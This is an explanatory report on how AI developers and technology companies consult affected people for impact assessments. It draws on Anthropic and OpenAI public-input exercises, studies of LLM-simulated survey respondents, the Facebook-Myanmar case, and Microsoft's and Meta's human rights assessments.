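| Anthropic's public survey, late 2025 | 51,993 people in the United States | Choose among listed hopes, harms and policies | None |

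The invitation to the 2023 exercise read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers removed duplicates and unusable suggestions, which left 275 statements. They used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by estimating the probability that a member of each group would agree with it and multiplying the two probabilities. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

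*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because multiplying the scores gives each large opinion group something close to a veto. But the researchers grouped people by how they voted, not by what could happen to them. The smaller group had 386 members, so one member with an unusual problem could change its support by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

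About half the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each set of rules, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a disability rights principle from this exercise to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The public can evidently support a minority's interests when someone raises them.

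OpenAI asked each participant to rank answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers using the Model Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. This figure probably overstates support for the Model Spec itself, because the model was already trained on human preference data. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI made changes in response to some of them, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not check with participants that the final wording matched what they had meant.

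The later exercises are larger, but their effects are harder to trace. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and several governments used the Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, but it doesn't name any rule that a developer changed as a result. Anthropic says its interviews inform how it builds Claude and have led to a further study of users' wellbeing, but these claims are also hard for outsiders to check.

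Results also depend on whom a company asks. In Anthropic's public survey, 70% of people who don't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. A company that interviewed only its users would underestimate how common this worry is.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

These exercises measure general preferences, so they suit decisions that affect nearly everyone, such as how a chatbot should discuss an election. They are much less suited to finding rare harms.

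Suppose fraudsters have copied the voices of 0.1% of the population. A random panel of 1,000 people will include one of these victims on average. Each panel member has a 99.9% chance of not being a victim, so the chance that the panel includes no victims is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one victim is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

The developer would need to consult about 3,000 people to be 95% sure of reaching at least one victim. A survey as large as Anthropic's would include about 52 victims, enough to estimate victims' opinions to within about 14 percentage points, provided the survey includes a question about whether respondents have been victims.

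Real panels can do worse than this, because they aren't random samples of everyone. OpenAI's participants had to read English. Anthropic's 2023 survey used an online panel and excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends. It also could not balance the sample by race, because the survey company's tools did not track race. A job applicant who had never heard of generative AI could not take part, even if an employer had used a model in rejecting her.

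A developer can correct for small numbers by oversampling, or recruiting more members of a group than random selection would. If it added 200 victims of voice fraud to its panel, it could compare them with everyone else and see how the victims differed among themselves. But to report a figure for the whole population, it would have to weight those 200 people back down to their 0.1% share of the population. If every victim opposed voice copying and everyone else supported it, the overall result would be 99.9% in favour. The developer therefore has to report the victims' answers separately and decide how much they should count.

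Oversampling also works only for groups that the developer already knows about and can find. A developer can't recruit more applicants who were rejected by software if those applicants don't know about the software. Oversampling doesn't improve the questions either. Anthropic gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms, so a harm missing from the list would not have appeared in the results however many people took part.

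Assessors can still use a panel to help find people at risk by asking its members about people they know. In the Global Dialogues, 13.7% of participants said that someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI. At that rate, 137 members of a 1,000-person panel could pass on an invitation to an interview. Assessors already use this kind of snowballing on a smaller scale, and it is a better use of the panel than another question about general attitudes.

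### The participatory ceiling

Better sampling would not give participants more power over the model. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. They compared the methods developers were using with four modes of participation: consulting people about their preferences, including them in discussions of particular choices, collaborating with them on the design, and giving them ownership of the whole process. Most methods reached only consultation or inclusion, and participants' actual influence was usually limited to consultation.

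One of their two reasons for this is corporate control. A company answers to its shareholders, has little legal liability for what others do with its model, and risks public criticism if it invites campaigners to take part. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's staff decided how to select the rules, and their method removed contested questions, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first.

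The other reason is that a general-purpose model has no particular setting. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has less to contribute if a developer asks whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions". Such an abstract question doesn't draw on her local knowledge, which is the main thing she has to offer.

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers above the general-purpose model, which they call the "foundation". The "subfloor" serves one field, such as healthcare, and organisations such as charities, unions or local governments could own it. The "surface" is a particular product in a particular place. In one of their examples, doctors want software that transcribes appointments. Patient groups would pool recordings of different dialects, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and check it for known problems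 in the treatment of their communities, so no clinic would have to do all the testing itself. A clinic and its patients would then decide whether they wanted the software at all.

The exercises since 2024 mostly support the argument about corporate control. The number of participants rose from about 1,000 in 2023 to more than 80,000 in Anthropic's interviews, but participants did not gain more power. Only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and the survey gave respondents no way to take those decisions away from the companies.

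OpenAI's survey does answer a 2024 criticism by Suresh and colleagues that people could not tell how their input affected a model. OpenAI published its data and reported which kinds of proposals it had accepted or rejected, so participants can see more of what happened. But OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions, and it says it is less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

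The problem of context looks easier to solve. OpenAI asked about particular conversations instead of abstract values. CIP has gone further with Samiksha, a project in India with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays workers across the country for small data tasks. The workers write and judge questions about healthcare, farming, education and law. By the end of 2025 the project had more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages. These questions resemble part of a subfloor, since they give developers tests specific to a place and a field. But a farmer who finds that a model gives bad advice about pests still can't make the developer fix it.

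Panels have limited influence, partly because of choices that companies or legislators could change. A developer could promise in advance not to release a voice-copying feature until a panel of fraud victims and people losing their speech had agreed on the safeguards. That would give the panel power over one decision without asking it to govern every use of the model.

The proposed remedy also has gaps. All three case studies in the paper are hypothetical and concern fields with existing organisations, such as patient groups and journalists' unions. Job applicants rarely have such organisations. Victims of voice fraud don't encounter a legitimate product that they could refuse to take part in, so they would still need the developer to listen to them.

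### Asking a model to play the people

Some researchers and companies use a "silicon sample" instead of a panel. They give a language model a description, such as a 50-year-old woman with a degree who lives in Texas, and record how it answers survey questions in that role. This is attractive for impact assessments because a model can simulate an affected person, such as an asylum seeker, at any time and at almost no cost.

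The most encouraging results come from models given long interviews with the people they simulate. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study in which models given two-hour interviews reached 85% "normalised" accuracy on an American social survey. Normalising accounts for people not always repeating their own answers. If someone gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, and the simulation matches their answers 68% of the time, it scores 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. This is impressive, but the method still requires interviewing real people, and an assessor who can interview a rejected applicant for two hours should probably ask about the rejection directly.

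Short descriptions work much less well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. It compared each model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. On the American questions, the best model only tied with the table, at about 59% correct. On the international questions, the best model got 28% right and the table 39%.

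The models did better at estimating how a whole population would divide, especially when the researchers asked for percentages directly. They were worst at judging how much a person's identity affects their opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. When Chen and colleagues used the simulations to find which group held a view most strongly, the models picked the wrong group at least half the time. If they were equally unreliable at identifying who worries most about hiring software, an assessor could spend her interview budget on the wrong people.

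Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, looked more closely at marginalised groups. They studied 16 identities with 3,200 participants in the United States. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then compared the answers of four language models with both sets, using six measures for each model, to see which set they resembled more.

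When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models playing people with impaired vision gave answers closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. For non-binary people, it was 16 of 24. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it talked about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The count was highest for White people, at 23 of 24, so the problem was not limited to minorities. Wang and colleagues think this happens because text mentioning a group often comes from people outside it.

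The models also gave less varied answers than real members of nearly every group, which the researchers call flattening. This finding is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result, although they present theirs as the opposite of flattening. For example, if answers vary by 1 unit between groups and 9 units within them, group membership explains 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, of the variation. If a simulation makes the members of each group more alike by cutting the variation within groups to 1 unit, membership explains 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, although the groups are no further apart. In practice, the models also exaggerated the gaps between groups by two to four times.

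Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and much stronger ones are now available. But Chen and colleagues found that the larger models in their test stereotyped at least as much as the smallest, so greater capability alone may not help. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (October 2026) still warned that simulated populations could reinforce stereotypes if they replaced real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026) listed caricature and too little variation among the method's known faults.

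Accuracy also differs between groups within a country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) cites a Lithuanian study that found similar unevenness, where the averages looked plausible but the underlying pattern of answers was distorted.

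These studies could measure the errors only because real people had answered the same questions. An assessor who simulates asylum seekers because she can't reach any has nothing to check the answers against. Attitude surveys are also an easier test for simulated people than impact assessments, where the assessor may be looking for a harm that nobody has yet written about.

Simulations are more useful for preparing to meet people. Wang and colleagues accept them for pilot studies and for work that could distress participants. For example, before interviewing asylum seekers about a translation tool, an assessor could rehearse with a model and rewrite any questions that prove confusing or needlessly painful. She should treat the output as ideas to check, as with the stakeholder lists that models generate.

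An assessor who asks a model to simulate affected people may get better ideas if she leaves out demographic labels. Wang and colleagues found that details of a person's life and interests worked at least as well as race, gender or age for collecting a wide range of responses. For a hiring tool, "someone who has applied for thirty jobs while caring for a parent" is probably a better prompt than "a Black woman", and less likely to produce a caricature.

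### Summaries of what people said

Even when assessors consult real people, a model may select which of their words the assessors read. Anthropic used Claude to conduct its 80,508 interviews, sort them into categories and pick out representative quotations. No small team could have read them all closely. A problem that affected 0.1% of those users would come up in about 80 interviews, which is plenty to learn from if someone looks for them, but it would be missing from a chart of the most common concerns.

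OpenAI has come closest to testing this problem. Participants in its 2025 survey wrote and rated criteria for good answers to each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) produced two versions of the results in *CoVal*. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt. The short version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict, after similar ones were merged with a language model's help. The researchers acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

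One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version of the summary includes a request to explain the Islamic context in which people there accept the practice, but the short version leaves it out. The researchers then asked 982 people to rank new answers. The full version matched the crowd's preference between two answers 75% of the time, and the short version 76%. A summary can predict the average opinion well even after dropping an unusual opinion, so an assessor can't use this kind of accuracy to show that a summary is complete.

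Models can also miss what people imply. OpenAI compared automated and researcher-led methods of turning participants' comments into rules. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

Rowena Rodrigues of the research company Trilateral Research warns that human rights assessors can't treat AI summaries as a complete account of what affected people think. Her contribution appears in *No Walkovers*, which the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) published after a roundtable in June 2026. She argues that leaving out vulnerable people's views because they are difficult or look statistically insignificant undermines the assessment. She wants people, not software, to decide which concerns matter most, and to record which tools they used and who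 checked the results. She offers no new data, but OpenAI's experience supports her argument.

Suppose an assessor has transcripts of interviews with 400 job applicants, and three of them mention that the hiring tool stopped working with their screen reader. A summary of common themes would probably omit this complaint, but three reports may be enough to show that the tool shuts out blind people. The assessor could ask a language model to list every distinct problem, including those only one person mentioned, and to show where each appears. She could then read those transcripts in full, along with a random selection of the others in case the model missed something, and ask the three applicants whether her account of the problem was right.

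## How often are affected people consulted, and how does consultation fail?

Companies that build AI systems often consult their users, but surveys and interviews suggest that they seldom consult people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as job applicants. When they do, the consultation can fail in several ways, and talking to more people would fix only some of them.

### What practitioners say they do

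*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares guidance on consultation with what happens in companies. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, United Nations bodies and campaign groups, but left out guidance written by companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on commercial AI systems, asking most questions about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each.

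Of the 130 practitioners, 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32% said that their system affected non-users, but 11% had involved them. By contrast, 58% had involved typical users.

Of the 130 practitioners sampled, about 42 (32%) had systems that affected non-users, and about 14 (11%) had involved non-users. Even if all 14 were among those 42, two-thirds of the 42 had involved none. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group that their system affected. They found no significant difference, but with so few cases, the tests could easily have missed a real one.

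Practitioners' reasons for consulting people also differed from those of the organisations that write guidance. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders partly to give them more power over decisions. Only 11% of practitioners said they wanted to give agency to the people their system affected. The most common reasons were to understand people's needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the system easier to use (48%). Another 28% wanted to meet legal requirements, and they tended to rank this near the top of their reasons.

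The companies in this survey were therefore consulting mostly for knowledge, especially about their customers. A hiring tool's customer is the employer, so a company with these motives would talk to recruiters and could easily skip the applicants.

Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened at later stages. By then a company has usually decided what the system is for. None of the interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its intended users or the non-users it would affect. Three had used outside views to check whether a purpose managers had already chosen was worth pursuing.

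Some companies may not want to know what a consultation would find. Eight interviewees thought the findings might conflict with commercial interests, and seven said they could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This person had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said that managers cared only about the bad publicity.

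All these percentages are rough. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They could not search it for AI practitioners, so they filtered for related skills such as coding and added screening questions. The sample was mostly male and British. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people interested in the subject, which would make the figures too high. But a programmer may not know whom the company's policy staff have consulted, which would make them too low. The survey also covered AI systems of all kinds and product development in general, so it does not measure how often developers of general-purpose models consult people for an impact assessment.

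An earlier study of commercial AI labs by Groves and colleagues (2023) addressed that question more directly. According to Kallina and colleagues' summary, the practitioners interviewed favoured public participation and knew how to do it well, but rarely reported any at their own workplaces, which they blamed on the time and money it takes. Since the researchers had chosen people with a positive attitude towards participation, it may have been even rarer elsewhere.

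That finding is now partly out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have surveyed the public. But the surveys do not show that developers have become more likely to seek out rejected applicants or victims of voice fraud.

### Facebook in Myanmar: five years of warnings

The best-documented failure of consultation on a technology with open-ended uses is Facebook's in Myanmar. Facebook is a social media platform, not a general-purpose model, but its users also put it to purposes the company had not chosen. People in Myanmar used it to read the news, organise protests, complain about public services and sell goods. Others used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom the state denies citizenship. The News Feed algorithm ranked the posts each user saw.

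In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission later called for senior officers to be prosecuted for genocide and described social media's role as "significant".

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) gives a detailed timeline of what people told Facebook beforehand. In November 2012, Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local technology organisation, raised the problem of hate speech with Facebook's director of global public policy at a conference in Azerbaijan. She raised it again in Indonesia in 2013 and at the company's headquarters in California in March 2014.

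That July, a false rumour on Facebook that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman set off deadly riots in the city of Mandalay. Local organisations had tried to warn the company through a private Facebook group, but nobody answered. On the third day of the riots the government blocked Facebook. Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, contacted the company about the block and got an immediate reply.

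In March 2015 Schissler went to Facebook's headquarters and presented evidence that hate speech on the platform was leading to killings. Over lunch an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. Two months later David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology organisation Phandeeyar, told staff that Facebook risked playing the part radio stations had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the military campaign began.

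Facebook took some small steps, translating its content rules, the Community Standards, into Burmese and releasing stickers that users could post on hateful messages to promote peace. Activists noticed that the stickers were backfiring, because the algorithm counted each one as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed the post to more people. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator working on Myanmar, based in Dublin.

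Amnesty International campaigns for Meta (formerly Facebook) to compensate the Rohingya, and much of its timeline comes from the activists who gave the warnings. Meta, which was facing lawsuits, declined to give its own account of those years. But the main point is hardly in dispute. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough, and BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook paid for, also traces the complaints back to 2012.

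In April 2018 civil society organisations in Myanmar sent an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. They described messages that had spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021) misdates the letter to April 2019 in its main text, but its footnote gives 5 April 2018, and one of BSR's interviewees referred to the letter in the summer of 2018.

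### The assessment of 2018

BSR carried out its assessment between May and September 2018. Facebook could comment on it, but BSR controlled the contents. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, once to join discussions that Facebook had organised and once independently. They consulted around 60 people, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors.

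BSR spoke to 60 people, or roughly one for every 330,000 of the about 20 million Facebook users in Myanmar at the time. Sixty well-chosen people can tell an assessor a great deal, so who they were matters more than how many there were. BSR counted rights-holders and other stakeholders together, so readers cannot tell how many of the 60 were at risk themselves. It kept their identities confidential, which was sensible because people in Myanmar had gone to prison for Facebook posts, but it does not say whether any of them were Rohingya. It interviewed some people outside Myanmar but does not describe any visit to the refugee camps in Bangladesh.

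The people BSR did consult gave it specific, practical advice. They wanted moderators to see whole comment threads instead of single comments, and pointed out that users in Myanmar often copied and pasted posts instead of sharing them, which made harmful posts harder to trace. Most were more worried about violence than about Facebook removing too much, a priority that an assessor in California would have struggled to guess. One explained that people in Myanmar cared less about restrictions on speech than many foreigners did because "our proximity to offline harm is much greater".

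BSR found that hate speech and incitement were highly likely to continue. It judged that Facebook was "directly linked" to these harms through its users' actions but had not caused or contributed to them. This classification mattered to the Rohingya because Facebook would have had to help remedy the harms if it had contributed to them.

### Checking the critics against the text

Latonero and Agarwal's main criticisms are that BSR did not discuss how the News Feed algorithm affected human rights, or examine how the long persecution of the Rohingya shaped what happened when Facebook became popular.

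They are largely right about News Feed. BSR describes it as a ranked series of posts and suggests using it to promote reliable or peaceful content, but never assesses whether its ranking helped hatred to spread. This is odd, because the people BSR consulted wanted Facebook to use its own data to study how hate speech moved between users, and BSR included this among its recommendations. BSR left that question to future research but still concluded that Facebook had not contributed to the harm.

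The criticism about the Rohingya is also fair, though slightly overstated. BSR mentions them in passing, for example as a minority without citizenship, and refers readers to other reports on human rights in Myanmar, but it does not name them in its findings on discrimination. Latonero and Agarwal argue that any human rights assessment in Myanmar should have started with the Rohingya. This seems right, since under the Guiding Principles, companies should put the most severe harms first.

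Other criticisms don't match BSR's report. BSR says that Facebook "does contribute" to violations of free expression when it removes posts by mistake, but Latonero and Agarwal write that BSR found Facebook did not cause or contribute to any human rights harms. They also write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after UN investigators had found genocide, although BSR began work in May 2018 and the investigators' report came out that August. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, an early critique on a law blog, criticizes BSR for never considering whether Facebook was directly linked to harm, but BSR used that category for hate speech.

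BSR's best defence is that it set itself a narrower task. It states that the assessment was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission, that its conclusions depended on information from Facebook and others, and that it focused more on the future than the past. It also says that the assessment did not cover how well Facebook carried out its policies. The UN investigators did not examine the algorithms either. One of them, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty International that they had no information about how the algorithms worked.

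These limits explain why BSR did not investigate the events of 2017, but they don't justify leaving out News Feed. An assessor looking ahead has good reason to examine a ranking system that the company still runs and can change. The omission also left a continuing risk unexamined. Amnesty International cites an internal Facebook document from 2020 about a video by Wirathu, a leading anti-Rohingya campaigner whom the company had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the video's views had come from Facebook automatically playing it after other videos.

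In *Facebook's Role in Myanmar*, Douek (2018) gives a more balanced verdict on BSR's assessment. She thinks BSR played down Facebook's responsibility and seems to have overlooked News Feed. She credits Facebook with publishing the assessment in full, though it did so just before the US midterm elections, when few journalists were paying attention. She adds that after BSR's warnings about Myanmar's 2020 election, Facebook could no longer say it had not foreseen the risks.

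### Five ways to fail

The survey and the Myanmar case show five distinct failures. The table applies them to an imaginary developer whose model sorts job applications.

| Failure | Example | Would more consultation cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking too late | The developer first meets applicants after employers have installed the tool | Only for later decisions |
| Asking the wrong people | It interviews recruiters but no rejected applicants | Yes, if it looks for the people it missed |
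| Asking about the wrong thing | It asks whether the form is clear, but not whether software should rank people | Only with different questions, and often better access to the system |
| Hearing and not acting | Applicants show that the tool penalises career gaps, but nobody fixes it | No |
| Never reporting back | Applicants cannot find out whether anything changed | No |

Consultation can come too late to help the people affected. By the time BSR arrived in 2018, most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State, where the campaign took place, had already fled. Interviewing six hundred people instead of sixty would not have helped them more. Douek says a company should ideally assess its impacts when it enters a country, and Latonero and Agarwal argue that an assessment at that point would have revealed the danger.

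Facebook had no clear date of entry into Myanmar, because it had no office or staff there and people simply signed up as phones became affordable. A general-purpose model can spread in the same way, so it makes more sense to tie consultation to the company's decisions than to its arrival in a country. In 2016, for example, Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, which paid publishers according to how many people clicked on and viewed their articles. Research cited by Amnesty International found that legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Sensational and fake news sites had replaced them. Facebook could have asked local journalists about the scheme before launching it, even though it had missed the chance to consult anyone before its first users joined. The Anacé in Brazil have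 fewer such chances left to be consulted as construction continues on the data centre near them.

Consultation can fail by reaching the wrong people. The survey measures this failure more directly than any other. It found that fewer practitioners involved non-users than had systems that affected them. In Myanmar, BSR's interviewees noticed the same problem in Facebook's contacts. They urged the company to go beyond the government and large civil society organisations, and to meet poor and rural people outside the two largest cities, as well as Muslims and other groups at risk of hate speech.

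More consultation would help only if the company looked for the people it had missed. BSR would have learned little about life as a Rohingya from another 60 interviews with investors and officials in Yangon. Some of the people most at risk had moved to another country, so an assessor who worked only inside Myanmar would not have met them.

Consultation can fail because assessors ask about the wrong thing. BSR reports that its discussions focused heavily on Facebook's Community Standards, and that local people mostly wanted Facebook to enforce them better. If an assessor asks about content moderation, people will answer about that. Similarly, practitioners in the survey who tested prototypes asked people about a product whose purpose was already settled, and Rio Tinto consulted the traditional owners of Juukan Gorge without showing them the plans that would have spared the rock shelters.

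Changing the questions would have helped, but probably not enough. Affected people could see what News Feed did but not how it worked. Madden told Amnesty International that he and his colleagues had pointed out to Facebook how quickly dangerous posts spread. Finding out why required the company's data, some of which Facebook's researchers had. In 2016 an internal presentation on extremism in large German political groups attributed 64% of all "extremist group joins" to the company's recommendation tools. An assessor could have combined Madden's observation with that finding, but only if Facebook had shared the research. For a language model used in hiring, an assessor could similarly combine what applicants say about their rejections with tests of how the model scores their CVs.

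Consultation can fail when a company hears warnings but doesn't act on them. Well-informed people warned Facebook staff in person at its headquarters. Companies receive many warnings, some of them wrong, so it would be unfair to blame Facebook for every one it set aside. But these were specific and consistent, and the 2014 Mandalay riots had already borne them out.

To fix this, Facebook needed more Burmese-speaking moderators and someone with the authority to change the product, even if that slowed growth. A sixth or seventh trip to California would not have provided either. The survey suggests that the problem is common, since nearly half of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees said the hard part was getting their organisation to act on what people had told them. More consultation may even do harm in these conditions, because it takes up the time of people who have already given their answer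 and lets the company cite its meetings as evidence of concern.

**Consultation can fail because the company never reports back.** During the Mandalay riots, local organisations got no reply from Facebook at all. By 2018 the problem was less obvious. When BSR passed on people's suggestions for better moderation, it found that Facebook already knew about the problems or had a process for dealing with them, but the people making the suggestions had no way of knowing this. One told BSR that it sometimes felt as if Facebook had "outsourced the job to us".

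Reporting back takes little effort compared with most of what Facebook needed to do. BSR's interviewees praised the phone company Telenor for holding regular public briefings in Myanmar, where people could ask it questions, and wanted Facebook to publish figures on the posts it removed in the country. Facebook had a legitimate reason to withhold some details, because people spreading hatred could have evaded its moderation rules if they knew exactly what they were. But it could still have told Schissler and Madden what it had decided to do about their warnings. Without an answer, they could not tell whether the company disagreed with them, had misunderstood them or had assigned nobody to the problem, so they did not know what further evidence might change its mind.

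## Do the finished assessments change anything?

A company can consult the right people in good time and then release exactly the product it had always planned. It can also make a real improvement that nobody outside can connect with the consultation. Outsiders never see the product that the company would have released without an assessment, so they have to judge mostly from documents. A reader can ask five questions about any assessment:

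1. Has the company published it, or only a summary?
2. Can a reader find out who took part and what they said?
3. Can a reader connect a decision, including a refusal, to a particular finding?
4. Did the findings reach someone who could still have stopped or delayed the release?
5. Can affected people challenge the findings, or complain later about harm that the assessor missed?

### Microsoft and the US police

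In 2021 a group of Microsoft shareholders proposed a resolution calling for an independent assessment of how the company's products affected Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. They withdrew the resolution when Microsoft agreed to commission an assessment from the law firm Foley Hoag. *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (Smith, Hart and colleagues, 2023) examined what Microsoft licenses to US police and immigration authorities. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, resembles a general-purpose model in that customers decide how to use it.

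Microsoft published the whole assessment, but about six months later than it had promised, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. Open MIC, which supports shareholder campaigns at technology companies, was one of the organisations the assessors had interviewed.

Smith and colleagues heard from more than 50 people, including 11 senior Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations. They kept individual comments anonymous but asked the organisations for permission to name them, and 19 agreed. Microsoft had said the assessor would focus on people of colour and other vulnerable communities. In describing their interviews, the assessors mention racial justice and immigrant rights groups, academics, investors and former officials, but not anyone interviewed because the police had stopped them or immigration officers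 had detained them.

Readers can still learn a good deal about what the groups said. Many of them discussed the Domain Awareness System, a surveillance system that Microsoft helped develop for the New York police. None said that Microsoft had asked for their views when it developed and sold the system. Smith and colleagues concluded that Microsoft was directly linked to any abuses the system made possible but had not contributed to them, though they called the question "a close one". This conclusion meant that Microsoft had no duty to help remedy any harm, but Smith and colleagues suggested that it consider helping anyway.

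It is harder to trace any decision to the assessment. Of its 23 recommendations, 21 are for Microsoft to "consider" something, and the document includes no reply from the company. One recommendation was to add human rights options to the online form that employees use to report concerns. Microsoft added a similar section in 2025, but presented the change as part of its response to a scandal involving a different customer. An outsider cannot tell whether the 2023 recommendation influenced the change. The assessment also came too late to stop the release of products that police forces were already using.

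### The warning that fell outside the assessment

The scandal concerned a subject Microsoft had excluded from the assessment. The shareholders had wanted the assessment to cover military customers, but Microsoft's executives argued that this would make it too broad. The assessors discussed the exclusion with about twenty civil society representatives, many of whom were disappointed. Some warned that foreign governments could use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities, and some organisations cited reports that Israeli law enforcement was using Azure. Smith and colleagues recorded these warnings and suggested a separate assessment of Microsoft's military business.

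On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls it had obtained through mass surveillance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that a law firm the company hired found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report. In September Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services that Israel's defence ministry was using.

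IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in the United States, notes in a shareholder proposal that journalists found the misuse and Microsoft's own due diligence did not. Microsoft's privacy rules partly explain this, because the company does not look at its customers' content and its investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records. Customers such as hospitals and newspapers have good reason to want that protection. But a company that cannot see what its customers are doing depends more than most on outside warnings, and Microsoft had received such warnings two years earlier.

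### Two assessments for Meta

Foley Hoag also assessed Meta's effects in India, where critics accused the company of letting hate speech spread. Meta, then called Facebook, commissioned the work in 2019, and the assessors interviewed 40 civil society representatives, academics and journalists, according to the digital rights group Access Now. In July 2022 Meta included a summary in its first human rights report. It told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish anything more.

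People had told the assessors that Meta's content moderation was biased, and the best-known allegation was that it favoured India's ruling party. Meta's summary says the assessors did not examine whether this was true, a gap that TIME reported. The 40 people interviewed cannot check how the assessors used what they said. The same law firm wrote Microsoft's published assessment, so the difference in openness was probably due to the client.

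Meta was much more open about Israel and Palestine. After the violence there in May 2021, it commissioned a quicker exercise than a full HRIA from BSR, which made 21 recommendations. *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact* (Sissons, 2022) gave the company's first response, which was to carry out ten of them, four more in part, study six and take no action on one.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress by June 2025, and it had decided against further action on four others. However, Meta had completed four of the 16 before it responded to BSR in 2022, and its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation. The assessment can therefore account for at most 12 completed changes, some of which may be partial.

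At least one change is easy to trace to an assessment. BSR recommended sending Arabic posts to moderators who understood the dialect, and Meta launched a system that does so in November 2024, two years after the recommendation and more than a year into a new war in Gaza. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh also welcomed an overhaul of Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, while pressing the company to carry out the rest of BSR's recommendations (PNN, *7amleh calls on Meta to fully implement BSR report recommendations*, 2023).

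Meta's refusals are just as informative, because it published candid reasons that campaigners can dispute. It decided not to extend more specific explanations to the remaining cases in which it penalises users for a post, citing higher priorities. It also decided not to track how often particular groups are attacked, for example in antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources.

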